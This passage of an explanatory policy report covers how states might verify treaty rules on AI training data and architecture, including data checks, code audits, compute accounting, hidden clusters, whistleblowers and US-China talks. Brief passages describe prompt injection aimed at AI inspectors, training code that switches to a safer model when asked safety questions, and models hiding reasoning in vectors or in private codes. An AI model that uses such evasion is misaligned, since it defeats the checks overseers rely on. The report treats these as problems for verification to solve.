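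A third check uses a reference model trained on data that the verifier trusts. If the model predicts a document far worse than similar ones, the document may contain something hidden. Scrambled data should be easy to notice, because a model that assigns equal probability to 100,000 tokens has a loss of about 11.5, compared with perhaps 3 on ordinary text. But the check could miss a paper on making viruses more contagious, because the paper is in ordinary English, which the model may predict very well.

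Finally, an AI model can read the documents and judge their meaning. Reading takes about two operations per weight per token, so a model with a billion weights could read all of Olmo 3's training text for

2 × 10⁹ × 5.5 × 10¹² = 1.1 × 10²² FLOP,

or 1% of the compute used to train Olmo 3. Larger models could examine whatever the small one flagged. The prover might hide instructions to the inspector in the documents, a trick known as prompt injection, and Cankaya considers resistance to such attacks an open research question. Baker and colleagues give no measured error rates for any of the four checks, so it's hard to say how much a verifier could rely on them.

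Synthetic data is the hardest case. A prover could have another model turn forbidden papers into exercises that teach the same facts in different words. The exercises would look statistically normal and have no outside source, so the verifier would have to examine the program that wrote them, then the model inside that program, and perhaps the data used to train that model.

### Tests for code

Code is much easier to check than data because there is so much less of it. A verifier can examine every line of a training program, but nobody can carefully read 5.5 trillion tokens of training data.

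The first test is whether the training code follows the fixed structure that Baker and colleagues propose for reruns, in which the code computes a loss, then gradients, then an update. Common optimisers and several reinforcement learning methods fit this structure. Most of the remaining opportunities for cheating are in the network itself and its loss.

Formal verification can remove some of those opportunities by proving mathematically that a program always behaves in a certain way, for example that the code for the network never loads a second set of weights. However, developers may have to write their code in a very restrictive style, which could slow them down considerably.

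An AI model can look for tricks in the rest. For instance, a dishonest program might switch to a safer model whenever it receives a question about safety. Finding every such trick is extremely difficult, but Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier doesn't need to. It knows which inputs the prover declared, so it only needs to establish that no trick affected the results on those inputs.

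*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel et al., 2024) listed verifying a model's architecture and training procedure as an unsolved problem. Since then, researchers have proposed the fixed structure for training code and a formula for hidden reasoning depth, and Gensyn has made a training run exactly repeatable. The problem now has plausible solutions, but no hostile expert team has tried to defeat them on a frontier model.

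### From rule to answer: no pathogen sequences

Suppose a treaty adopts the rule described earlier, which bans stretches of 200 letters that are at least 90% identical to part of a listed genome. A trusted cluster could test this as follows:

1. The parties agree on the list and the two numbers. This takes expert judgement.
2. The prover loads its files, and the cluster checks their hashes against the earlier commitments or the record from the network taps.
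3. A program converts the files to a standard form by unpacking them, removing spaces and line numbers, and adding the complementary strand of any DNA. People have to judge which formats to cover.
4. The program compares every stretch of 200 letters with the listed genomes.
5. If it finds a match, a second test decides whether an agreed exception applies, perhaps for vaccine research. This may require judgement again.
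6. The general checks look for disguised data, and the prover has to explain the origin of anything suspicious. How strange a file must look before it counts as suspicious is also a judgement.
7. The cluster reports "pass" if nothing remains unexplained. Otherwise it reports "fail", perhaps with the hashes of the files in question.

The search in step 4 will almost never raise a false alarm by chance, because two random stretches of 200 letters have a probability of roughly 10⁻⁸⁴ of agreeing in at least 180 places. False alarms will instead occur when a harmless organism shares a stretch of DNA with a listed one.

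Step 6 is far less precise. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, Olmo 3's training set contains about 5.5 billion documents. An AI inspector that wrongly flagged one in a million would raise 5,500 false alarms. A person would normally check these, but the verifier's staff aren't allowed to read them. A stronger model could recheck them instead. If it wrongly confirmed one in a hundred, 55 would remain, few enough for the prover to let inspectors look at them under supervision. But the two models may make the same mistakes, which would leave many more.

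False alarms can also damage the agreement itself. Cankaya points out that treating every fault as a deliberate violation would soon destroy it, while accepting every excuse would encourage cheating. The two sides therefore need to agree beforehand how much more the prover must reveal at each stage of an investigation.

A "pass" would mean that the cluster found no listed sequence in any format it can recognise. The model could still have learned about the same viruses from written descriptions, which this rule doesn't cover.

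### From rule to answer: no hidden-vector reasoning

For a ban on reasoning in hidden vectors, the parties could use Redwood Research's depth formula with a limit of 20,000.

1. The parties agree on the formula, the limit and what counts as a readable step. Most of the judgement happens here.
2. The verifier reruns parts of the training to confirm the declared code. It also regenerates a sample of recorded answers, in case the finished model runs on different code.
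3. A program turns the code into a diagram of operations and finds the longest chain that doesn't pass through a token.
4. If the number of loops depends on the input, the program uses the highest number that the code allows. Formal verification could prove that the code never exceeds it. If there is no maximum, the model fails.
5. The cluster reports "pass" if the result is at most 20,000.

The example network with 64 layers would pass even if it used all its layers twice for each token. Using them four times would give a depth of 21,760, which fails. Every computer that runs the test as written should get the same answer, so this test is much less prone to error than a search through billions of documents. Its mistakes would mostly come from the definition of depth, which counts harmless calculations that give DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth.

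Passing the test doesn't show that people can understand the tokens, because a model could write its reasoning in a private code. If the rule also requires readable reasoning, an AI inspector would have to read a sample of it and judge whether it explains the model's answers. Cankaya mentions a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI auditor reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A treaty would need to specify what happens after an "unsure" answer.

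### Should the test be public?

If the verifier publishes its test, outside experts can look for mistakes and the prover can confirm that the test won't leak its secrets. But the prover can also run the test privately and adjust its data until the data passes, for example by changing just enough letters in a genome to get below the 90% threshold. A secret test is harder to cheat but also harder to trust, because the verifier could rig it to fail an honest prover. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some parts of the tests and keeping others confidential.

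It can help if the developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test texts, as in Liang and colleagues' method. States could do the same with datasets. The verifier could also commit to its secret test in advance, so that it couldn't change the test after seeing who would pass. If the prover disputed a failure, a third party could examine the original test. This works best when the verifier has many tests, because each one loses some of its value once the prover has seen it.

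Cankaya's design also lets the verifier retest old records with newer software. A prover who disguises forbidden data today would have to fool both current tests and the better ones developed over the next few years. Discovery three years later may be too late to stop the model, but the prospect of it could still deter a state that wants to avoid exposure.

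## How would a verifier know that no training run was left out?

A country could pass every test on its declared models and still train a forbidden one in secret. Two claims in the framework of Baker and colleagues cover this gap. Claim 2.A is that the declarations leave out no large job on the known chips, and claim 2.B is that there is no large hidden cluster. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calls the second of these "completeness". A rule on data or architecture depends on both claims, even if it sets no limit on compute.

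Finding omitted runs also depends on checking the declared ones. Suppose a developer declares a network of a trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens, or about 10²⁶ FLOP, but actually trains a network half that size on the same data. The real run takes half the compute, and the developer can use the rest to train a secret model without leaving a gap in its records. Before counting the declared run's compute, the verifier has to confirm the network's architecture and the amount of data, for example by rerunning parts of the training.

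### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the work that the known chips could have done with the work that the declared jobs needed. In outline, the verifier would:

1. Count the chips and the hours they ran. Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters on each server, protected by seals and cameras, along with inspections for hidden cables and generators.
2. Estimate how much work the chips could have done in that time. This is the number of chip-hours times the chip's peak speed times its utilisation, the share of peak speed that useful work reaches.
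3. Subtract each declared job, after checking that it happened as declared.
4. Work out whether a violation could fit into the remainder.

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 H100 chips and the period is 90 days, which gives 10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million chip-hours. The records might look like this:

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Declared training, including failed runs | 14.2 |
| Answering users' questions | 5.9 |
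| Chips switched off or under repair | 0.8 |
| Unexplained | 0.7 |
| Total | 21.6 |

An H100 can do almost 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, a realistic figure for training, it does about 4 × 10¹⁴. The unexplained time could therefore hold a run of

0.7 million × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is what 324 of the chips could do in 90 days, or the whole cluster in just under three.

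### What could a developer do with 10²⁴ FLOP?

The answer depends on the rule. The thresholds collected by Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, and the models discussed earlier give a sense of scale:

| Possible secret run | FLOP | How many would fit |
|---|---|---|
| A model at the threshold of SB 53, California's law on frontier developers | 10²⁶ | 0.01 |
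| A model at the EU's threshold | 10²⁵ | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.3 |
| Olmo 3's main run | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.9 |
| A biological-sequence model at the former US reporting threshold | 10²³ | 10 |
| One of O'Brien and colleagues' test models | 3.14 × 10²² | 32 |
| Further training of a 500-billion-weight model on their biothreat text | 9.2 × 10²⁰ | 1,100 |

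If the treaty only restricts how states build frontier models, the compute left unaccounted for matters little, because a country couldn't secretly train a rival to its best declared model with 1% of the compute. But if the treaty bans small models specialised in pathogen sequences, the same leftover compute is enough to train ten of them at the size that once required a report to the US government. A draft treaty by MIRI researchers would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP, so the leftover compute would be enough for one training run at the 10²⁴ limit or ten fine-tuning runs at the 10²³ limit.

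Fine-tuning is the hardest case because the developer starts with a capable model. The last run in the table would take about 635 chip-hours. To rule it out by accounting alone, the verifier would have to explain 99.997% of the cluster's time.

Controlling the starting model may be more practical. Baker and colleagues suggest that on-chip features or network taps might let a verifier confirm that a frontier model stays contained. For example, the developer could encrypt every copy of the weights so that only monitored chips can decrypt them. A secret fine-tuning run on other chips would then have no weights to start from, unless somebody had already smuggled out a copy.

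### Why the remainder is uncertain

The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either one can be larger than the remainder itself. Suppose the developer's engineers secretly raise utilisation from 40% to 44%. They finish the declared jobs with about 1.8 million chip-hours to spare, and the amount of secret work they could do grows from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

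The verifier could protect itself by assuming 44% efficiency from the start, but then an honest developer that runs at 40% would seem to be hiding about a tenth of its capacity. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such developers reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation, though a government may not want to improve a rival's training software.

Training software also repeats some calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips do 1.5 × 10²⁵. A cheater could claim the extra 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP were repetition and use them for something else. The treaty could cap repetition, but banning it would make training considerably less efficient.

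Power readings don't resolve this. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much secret work a trusted meter could fail to rule out, using measurements from Nvidia A100 chips. They express it as a share of the most work the machine could do in the declared number format:

- With a meter and a check of the number format, the limit is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because secret work could use faster, less precise arithmetic.
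- If the verifier also reruns the declared work, it falls to 0.34. This assumes that the verifier can observe the chip's clock speed, which no available method does reliably against a cheater.
- With further favourable assumptions about the secret work and the chip's idle power, it falls to 0.059.

These are worst-case limits, and a cheater might not reach them. But in a practical test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the machine's capacity without raising its energy use above what an honest run could need. Even the lowest limit is higher than the unexplained 3% in the example, and nobody has yet calculated the limit for a whole data centre. A verifier relying mainly on power meters should expect a remainder much larger than 0.7 million chip-hours.

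A verifier looking for a large training run needs no such estimate for groups of chips under a bandwidth cap, though those chips could still be used for hidden fine-tuning.

AI chips can also do non-AI work, such as scientific simulations, so a developer could label a secret training run as a weather forecast. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest moving non-AI work to ordinary processors or, if the work isn't sensitive, letting inspectors read the code.

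### Chips missing from the records

All of this covers only the chips the verifier knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement of a compute-based agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. Its review of eight proposals found that most of the attention went to the first task.

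New chips are relatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC dominates manufacturing, only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. That makes a chip registry like the one in Shavit's scheme realistic, provided companies document every transfer (a "chain of custody"). If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient today.

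Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million untraced. If these were as fast as the H100s in the example, they could do about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, roughly six times the estimated compute of Grok 4. The chips probably belong to many owners, but that figure is 3,000 times the remainder in the example. Even careful accounting at known clusters could therefore miss most of the risk.

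Some of the gaps would be deliberate. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that smuggled chips often leave no formal records, that governments might stockpile chips before a treaty takes effect, and that they may refuse to let rivals inspect military data centres.

Satellites can find large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. They can't rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner actively hides the site, so the cluster in the example might go unnoticed.

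A cheater could hide a training run in several places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a large cluster on the seabed is technically possible but very hard to maintain. Mines would be easier options, and ordinary industrial buildings would be easier still.

### Searching through the electricity grid

Parshall considers much smaller sites, each with 16 H100s. Such a site would use about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households, so it would stand out on its own electricity meter. It would be harder to notice if it shared a meter with a larger business. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 sites in the United States use enough electricity to hide one.

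Inspectors could visit these sites at random. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 130 sites over two years, and inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one with fewer than 3,000 visits a year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13 sites, so the same chance would take about 24,000 visits a year. By the same arithmetic, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP spread over two sites would take roughly 90,000. US workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year, so random inspections look practical for finding a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but not one of 10²⁴.

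These estimates assume that every inspection of a guilty site succeeds and that the grid data are genuine. Those assumptions may be reasonable for a government policing its own companies, but a rival government could falsify the data, use its own generators or hide the chips on a military base. It would also be unlikely to accept thousands of foreign inspections a year. Rahman puts the number of inspections that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear facilities at 18 a year.

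### Many small clusters working together

In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing a compressed summary of the changes, so an ordinary internet connection between sites may be enough.

Rahman estimated by simulation that a distributed run could exceed every compute threshold in current law using only clusters too small to require registration under any existing proposal. The simulation extrapolates far beyond published distributed runs, the largest of which trained a model with 72.7 billion weights using 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/200 of the SB 53 threshold. Splitting a run also wastes compute, generally more as the number of sites grows. But the largest published run already used about half the compute that went missing in the example, so the threat to rules on smaller models doesn't depend on extrapolation.

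Distributed training also means that the verifier has to add up unexplained compute across the whole country, and perhaps across its allies and foreign cloud providers. If a country has 100 clusters like the one in the example, each with 10²⁴ FLOP unexplained, it could not hide a frontier-scale run in any one of them, but across all of them it could hide a run of up to 10²⁶ FLOP, minus whatever is lost by splitting the run. Ansari compares dividing a run among several cloud companies to splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules.

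Rahman recommends a chip registry, inspections at short notice and rewards for whistleblowers. The registry should cover clusters with a lot of fast memory as well as those with a lot of computing power, because memory limits the size of the model that each site can hold. A memory limit forces a cheater to use more sites, which means more purchases to trace and more technicians who might talk. Monitoring internet traffic would help much less, since the data are encrypted and the volume is easy to disguise.

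### When the same ability takes less compute

As algorithms improve, the same amount of unexplained compute becomes more dangerous. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, two years from now 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. At the fastest, it will achieve what takes 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP today, more than any known training run has used. To keep the same level of protection over those two years, the verifier in the example would have to reduce the unexplained share from about 3% to 0.4% at the slowest rate, and to less than 0.001% at the fastest.

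How much this matters again depends on the rule's purpose. Declared models benefit from better algorithms too, so a secret model trained with 1% of the compute would probably still lag well behind them. That may be enough for states that mainly fear losing a race, but not if the rule is meant to keep a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, out of every model, because the compute needed for that ability keeps falling.

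States could respond by lowering their thresholds, but they would then have to find and monitor many more clusters. Barnett also proposes restricting research that makes training more efficient, but acknowledges that this would be hard to verify, especially if AI systems can do the research.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden clusters to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous training run shrinks. They are more optimistic about known chips, because inspectors can monitor each one and, as a last resort, switch it off. Their argument holds if the parties to a treaty are willing to shut clusters down, but it is less convincing if the clusters keep working, because the errors in compute accounting grow with the total work the chips do. A country can then hide a dangerous run that is smaller than those errors, even in a cluster that inspectors visit every day.

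## What could states use now, and what is still missing?

A secret training run may be too small for compute accounting to detect, but people still have to collect the data, write the code and start the job, and some of them may reveal it. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to learn from them: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. These methods and supervised inspections need no new hardware, so states could start with all four.

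### Whistleblowers

A frontier model has many potential witnesses. OpenAI publicly credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who might notice something, such as suppliers and the people who build and maintain data centres.

Suppose 300 people know about a violation and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

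1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If only ten people know, the chance is about 10%, and probably lower in practice, because a government would choose ten people it trusts.

Whistleblowers are therefore more useful for checking rules about architectures and main datasets than rules about small amounts of data. Many engineers work with a model's architecture, including those who train the model, make it faster and run it for users, so a forbidden design would be hard to hide from all of them. Quite a few people would also know which main datasets went into the model. But one or two engineers could add a small file of pathogen data without telling their colleagues.

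Employees also need a safe way to report what they know. Encrypted messages offer little protection if an employee's office has cameras or their computer has spyware. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier run a secure office near the developer's and that the developer regularly send relevant employees there. All visits would be the same length so that nobody could identify the whistleblowers.

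At the office, employees would read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work, on a screen that neither government's representative can see. The verifier would take only a hash from the computer, to confirm that the declaration on the screen is the one it received earlier. An engineer who had worked on a looped network but found a standard transformer in the declaration could report the difference. The rules would allow employees to describe a violation and say where to look, but not to hand over weights, data or code.

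The developer might send impostors or leave out the people who know most. The verifier could check the visitors' names against those on research papers and ask them questions that someone in their job should be able to answer.

Paying whistleblowers may help too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reported about $600 million in whistleblower awards in 2023, with each award worth 10–30% of the resulting fines. To discourage false accusations, a verifier could pay only when other evidence confirms the report. Baker and colleagues also suggest offering asylum, but they are unsure whether any incentive would work against a determined government that tries to keep its secrets within a small, loyal group.

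The UN Scientific Advisory Board also lists whistleblower protections among its verification methods. According to Congress Docket, the US Senate passed a related bill, the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), in May 2026 and sent it to the House. The bill would reward and protect people who report export control violations. This might help investigators find smuggled chips, but the bill doesn't cover false statements about a model's data or design.

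### Interviews, intelligence and inspections

An employee may reveal a violation by accident in an interview. A verifier could ask five engineers separately how many layers the network has and which datasets were the largest. Conspirators would have to agree on their answers beforehand, and might contradict one another about the details. But people can rehearse, and honest engineers also forget things. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because they could be abused.

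Intelligence agencies can work without the other country's cooperation. A stolen copy of the training code would be direct evidence of the architecture, and an intercepted list of files could reveal the training data. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. However, third parties may find such evidence hard to check. Countries with weaker intelligence services might have to rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

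Supervised inspections are also possible today. Ansari rates them "currently deployable", citing other researchers who found no technological obstacle to periodic visits. As in nuclear arms control, the host's representatives would accompany the inspectors, who could count chips, look for hidden rooms and check security cameras. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an inspector standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Unless the host lets inspectors read the code, they would help check data and architecture mainly by protecting the equipment that does the checking.

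| Method | Training data | Architecture | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Main sources, and sometimes hidden additions | Differences from the declared design | A small, loyal group may keep the secret |
| Interviews | Contradictory accounts of the sources | Contradictory accounts of the design | People can rehearse their answers |
| Intelligence | Stolen file lists or messages | Stolen code | Success is unpredictable, and others can't easily check the evidence |
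| Inspections | Very little without tools | Very little, unless the host shows the code | Visits are occasional and labour-intensive |

An employee's report can make technical checks much more effective, though it is not proof. In the earlier example, a verifier who reran 60 of 1,000 stretches of training at random had only a 6% chance of finding a single false one. If an employee named the day somebody added the forbidden data, the verifier could cover that whole day of a run like Olmo 3's by rerunning only about 25 stretches.

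### How soon could technical checks be ready?

Three assessments give different impressions of how close states are to verifying rules on data and architecture:

| Assessment | Today | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues (RAND, 2025) | Methods based on people offer some assurance, but cheaters could probably get around chip features and attached devices | Several independent methods could work, but the report gives no date |
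| Harack and colleagues (Oxford-led, 2025) | States can't verify rules on computations in data centres | They could after five years of serious effort |
| Ansari (April 2026) | Inspections are ready, but workload certificates and proofs of training still need research | Secure on-chip mechanisms could be widespread after 5.5 to 8 years |

Ansari rates methods on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. Workload certificates, proofs of training and separate guarantee processors are all rated "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Chip registries and location checks are closer to use, but they reveal less about a model than those methods would.

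The three assessments mostly agree about the present and disagree mainly about how long the remaining work will take. Five years from the Oxford-led report would be 2030. If chip companies had started when Ansari's paper appeared, its estimate would give a date between late 2031 and spring 2034.

Much of this difference arises because the assessments cover different equipment. Harack and colleagues would add simple verification devices to data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides can check. Ansari's estimate is for features inside new AI chips, which then have to replace the old ones. A treaty that relied on added devices could therefore start sooner.

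Baker and colleagues agree that attached devices could work with existing chips, but the unsolved problems they list are a reason to doubt the 2030 date. One is how to show from a cluster's internal traffic that it ran only the declared code. This matters more for a rule on data or architecture than for one on total compute. Cankaya's design would avoid part of the problem, but nobody has tried it on a real training run.

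Harack and colleagues reached their optimistic answer even though they assumed that distributed training would work well, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that a treaty might cover even secret military uses of AI, all of which make verification harder. The "serious effort" their answer depends on is more doubtful. Baker and colleagues found that most of the problems on their list were receiving little or no work in early 2025. They mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on guarantee processors, about one and a half times what it cost to train Olmo 3, and another $2–10 million expected for hardware mechanisms more generally.

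Some progress came after these assessments. For example, Ansari rated workload certificates low partly because Confidential Computing didn't yet work across several AI chips, but a company has since used it on a server with eight chips.

Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot programmes first, then asking the best security teams to attack the designs, and only then mass-producing the equipment. A useful pilot for data and architecture would include some deliberate violations in a real training run at a frontier company and measure how many the verifier found.

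States could also start with a rule that is easier to verify. If a treaty only requires developers to do something, such as train a model on agreed safety examples, the verifier doesn't have to search the country for hidden clusters.

### What have governments agreed?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but they have not announced any plan to verify each other's models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the planned talks to the May 2026 summit in Beijing. China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States did not issue a matching statement at first. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the United States announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after another summit that month.

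An incident channel lets governments warn each other when something goes wrong. It could create working relationships that verification would need, but it wouldn't show how a country had trained its models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group and several subgroups that would include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity experts. The format comes from existing talks between the US and Chinese armed forces on safety at sea and in the air.

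The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the two governments should share some information about emerging threats and about how to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens. Agreeing on such tests could help them decide which training data to restrict. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, goes further and recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures. An article on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, says there are encouraging signs that the two countries are converging on the importance of AI safety.

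Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. These are promises about how people use AI, and neither side has proposed a way to check them.

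Researchers have gone further than the governments. On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese, American and other authors on how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, but doesn't present the methods as ready to use. Some are more mature than others, and finding arrangements that both countries would accept will take further research, testing and work with authorities and companies. Even so, the paper is good evidence that experts from both countries can discuss verification as a shared technical problem.

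Employees of AI companies are also asking for better tools. In an open letter published on 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress counts more than 1,300 signatories. It reads the letter as claiming that frontier companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good response.

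Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that verification would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. For this, a verifier would need to know which models and code a country's chips run, not just how many chips it has, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to run AI systems that do research.

If the letter is right about automation, whistleblower programmes may soon have far fewer human witnesses. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as managers and data-centre staff. They also suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and report them. A government could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it would know about the violation.

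### Will American chip-tracking rules help?

US lawmakers have been working on a narrower problem, the smuggling of AI chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require safeguards that help detect whether someone has illegally diverted an exported chip. It passed a House committee on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

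By July, Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the act would probably be included in the Senate's annual defence bill. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) confirmed on 9 December that the defence bill for 2027 included language from the act. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill.

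A draft amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) called for a mechanism that "permits location verification". The committee's version of March 2026 gives the Commerce Department more options, including on-site audits and location signals, and allows it a year after the law takes effect to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which could give a site's owner time to move incriminating items before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound and applies equally to treaty inspections.

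The chip industry has given mixed accounts of whether tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said in an interview that Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do the tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

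Location features reveal nothing about a model's data or architecture, since a chip gives the same reply whatever job it is running. They could help states find hidden clusters, but only for the chips that the act covers. The act concerns exports, so China would learn nothing from it about clusters in the United States, and the United States would learn nothing about Huawei's chips in China. There may also be a technical benefit, since Ansari notes that the protected area of Nvidia's H100 could support secure location replies, and workload certificates would need similar protection for their signing keys.

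The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could give hackers new ways to attack the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, replies that location checks can protect privacy and don't allow government surveillance. That reply addresses the concern about government spying better than the one about hacking. Features that report on data and code would be more complicated than location checks, so they would need even more careful testing.

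### Objections to verifying data and architecture

The most obvious objection is espionage, because a device that can inspect secret data might also be used to steal it. Lawfare gives the usual reply, that a country can run agreed tests on its own secret data and reveal only the results. This works in principle, but both sides need hardware they can trust. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Confidential Computing can already do this on a limited scale for less sensitive work. Extremely sensitive work, which probably includes work involving a frontier model's weights, would require serious investment in data-centre security.

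Verification could also expose people's private data, since developers may have to keep records of what their users asked. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting these records after a few days, letting large customers keep their own, or exempting small customers. The verifier could also choose a random sample from a list of the records' hashes, so that the developer has to keep only the sampled records. The main protection against broader surveillance is to monitor only very large clusters, but better algorithms may lead states to lower the size threshold and monitor many more.

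Governments may also see foreign inspections as a threat to their sovereignty. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already conducts inspections in China with Chinese nuclear authorities, and suggests this could be a useful precedent for AI. These inspections show that China can accept foreign inspectors in a sensitive industry, but they cover civilian nuclear technology, while a single AI cluster might serve both companies and the armed forces.

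Giving the job to an international body could help, because a government may trust such a body more than it trusts a rival state. Baker and colleagues warn that such a body could take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services. As a compromise, a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews.

The objection is stronger when a verifier can switch off chips from abroad. Ansari expects many states to find this unacceptable, because whoever controlled the switch would have enormous leverage. Several governments could share control, but they would have to decide who holds the keys and what happens if one of them doesn't respond. Baker and colleagues propose a milder arrangement. A small set of the prover's own chips would issue the licences, and the verifier would monitor all communication with those chips, so it would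 know about every licence but couldn't refuse one.

A treaty on data and architecture doesn't need an off switch. The International Atomic Energy Agency looks for violations but mainly leaves enforcement to states, usually by reporting violations to the UN Security Council. States could also separate detection from enforcement for AI, though a violation might then continue while they argue about the response.

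Some proposed rules on data and architecture are meant to slow research, though critics may object that such rules would freeze it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement that would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous AI research, while keeping current, safe applications available. Better verification won't resolve their disagreement with people who want that research to continue.

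Narrower rules, such as a ban on training large models on a list of pathogen genomes, would interfere much less with AI research. Limits on architecture are riskier, because a formula written for today's transformers might block a safer design invented later. Small experiments could continue below the treaty's threshold, but developers would eventually have to test a promising design at full scale. Baker and colleagues recommend reviewing the rules periodically as understanding improves. Rivals may find this difficult too, since each could block a change that would help the other more.
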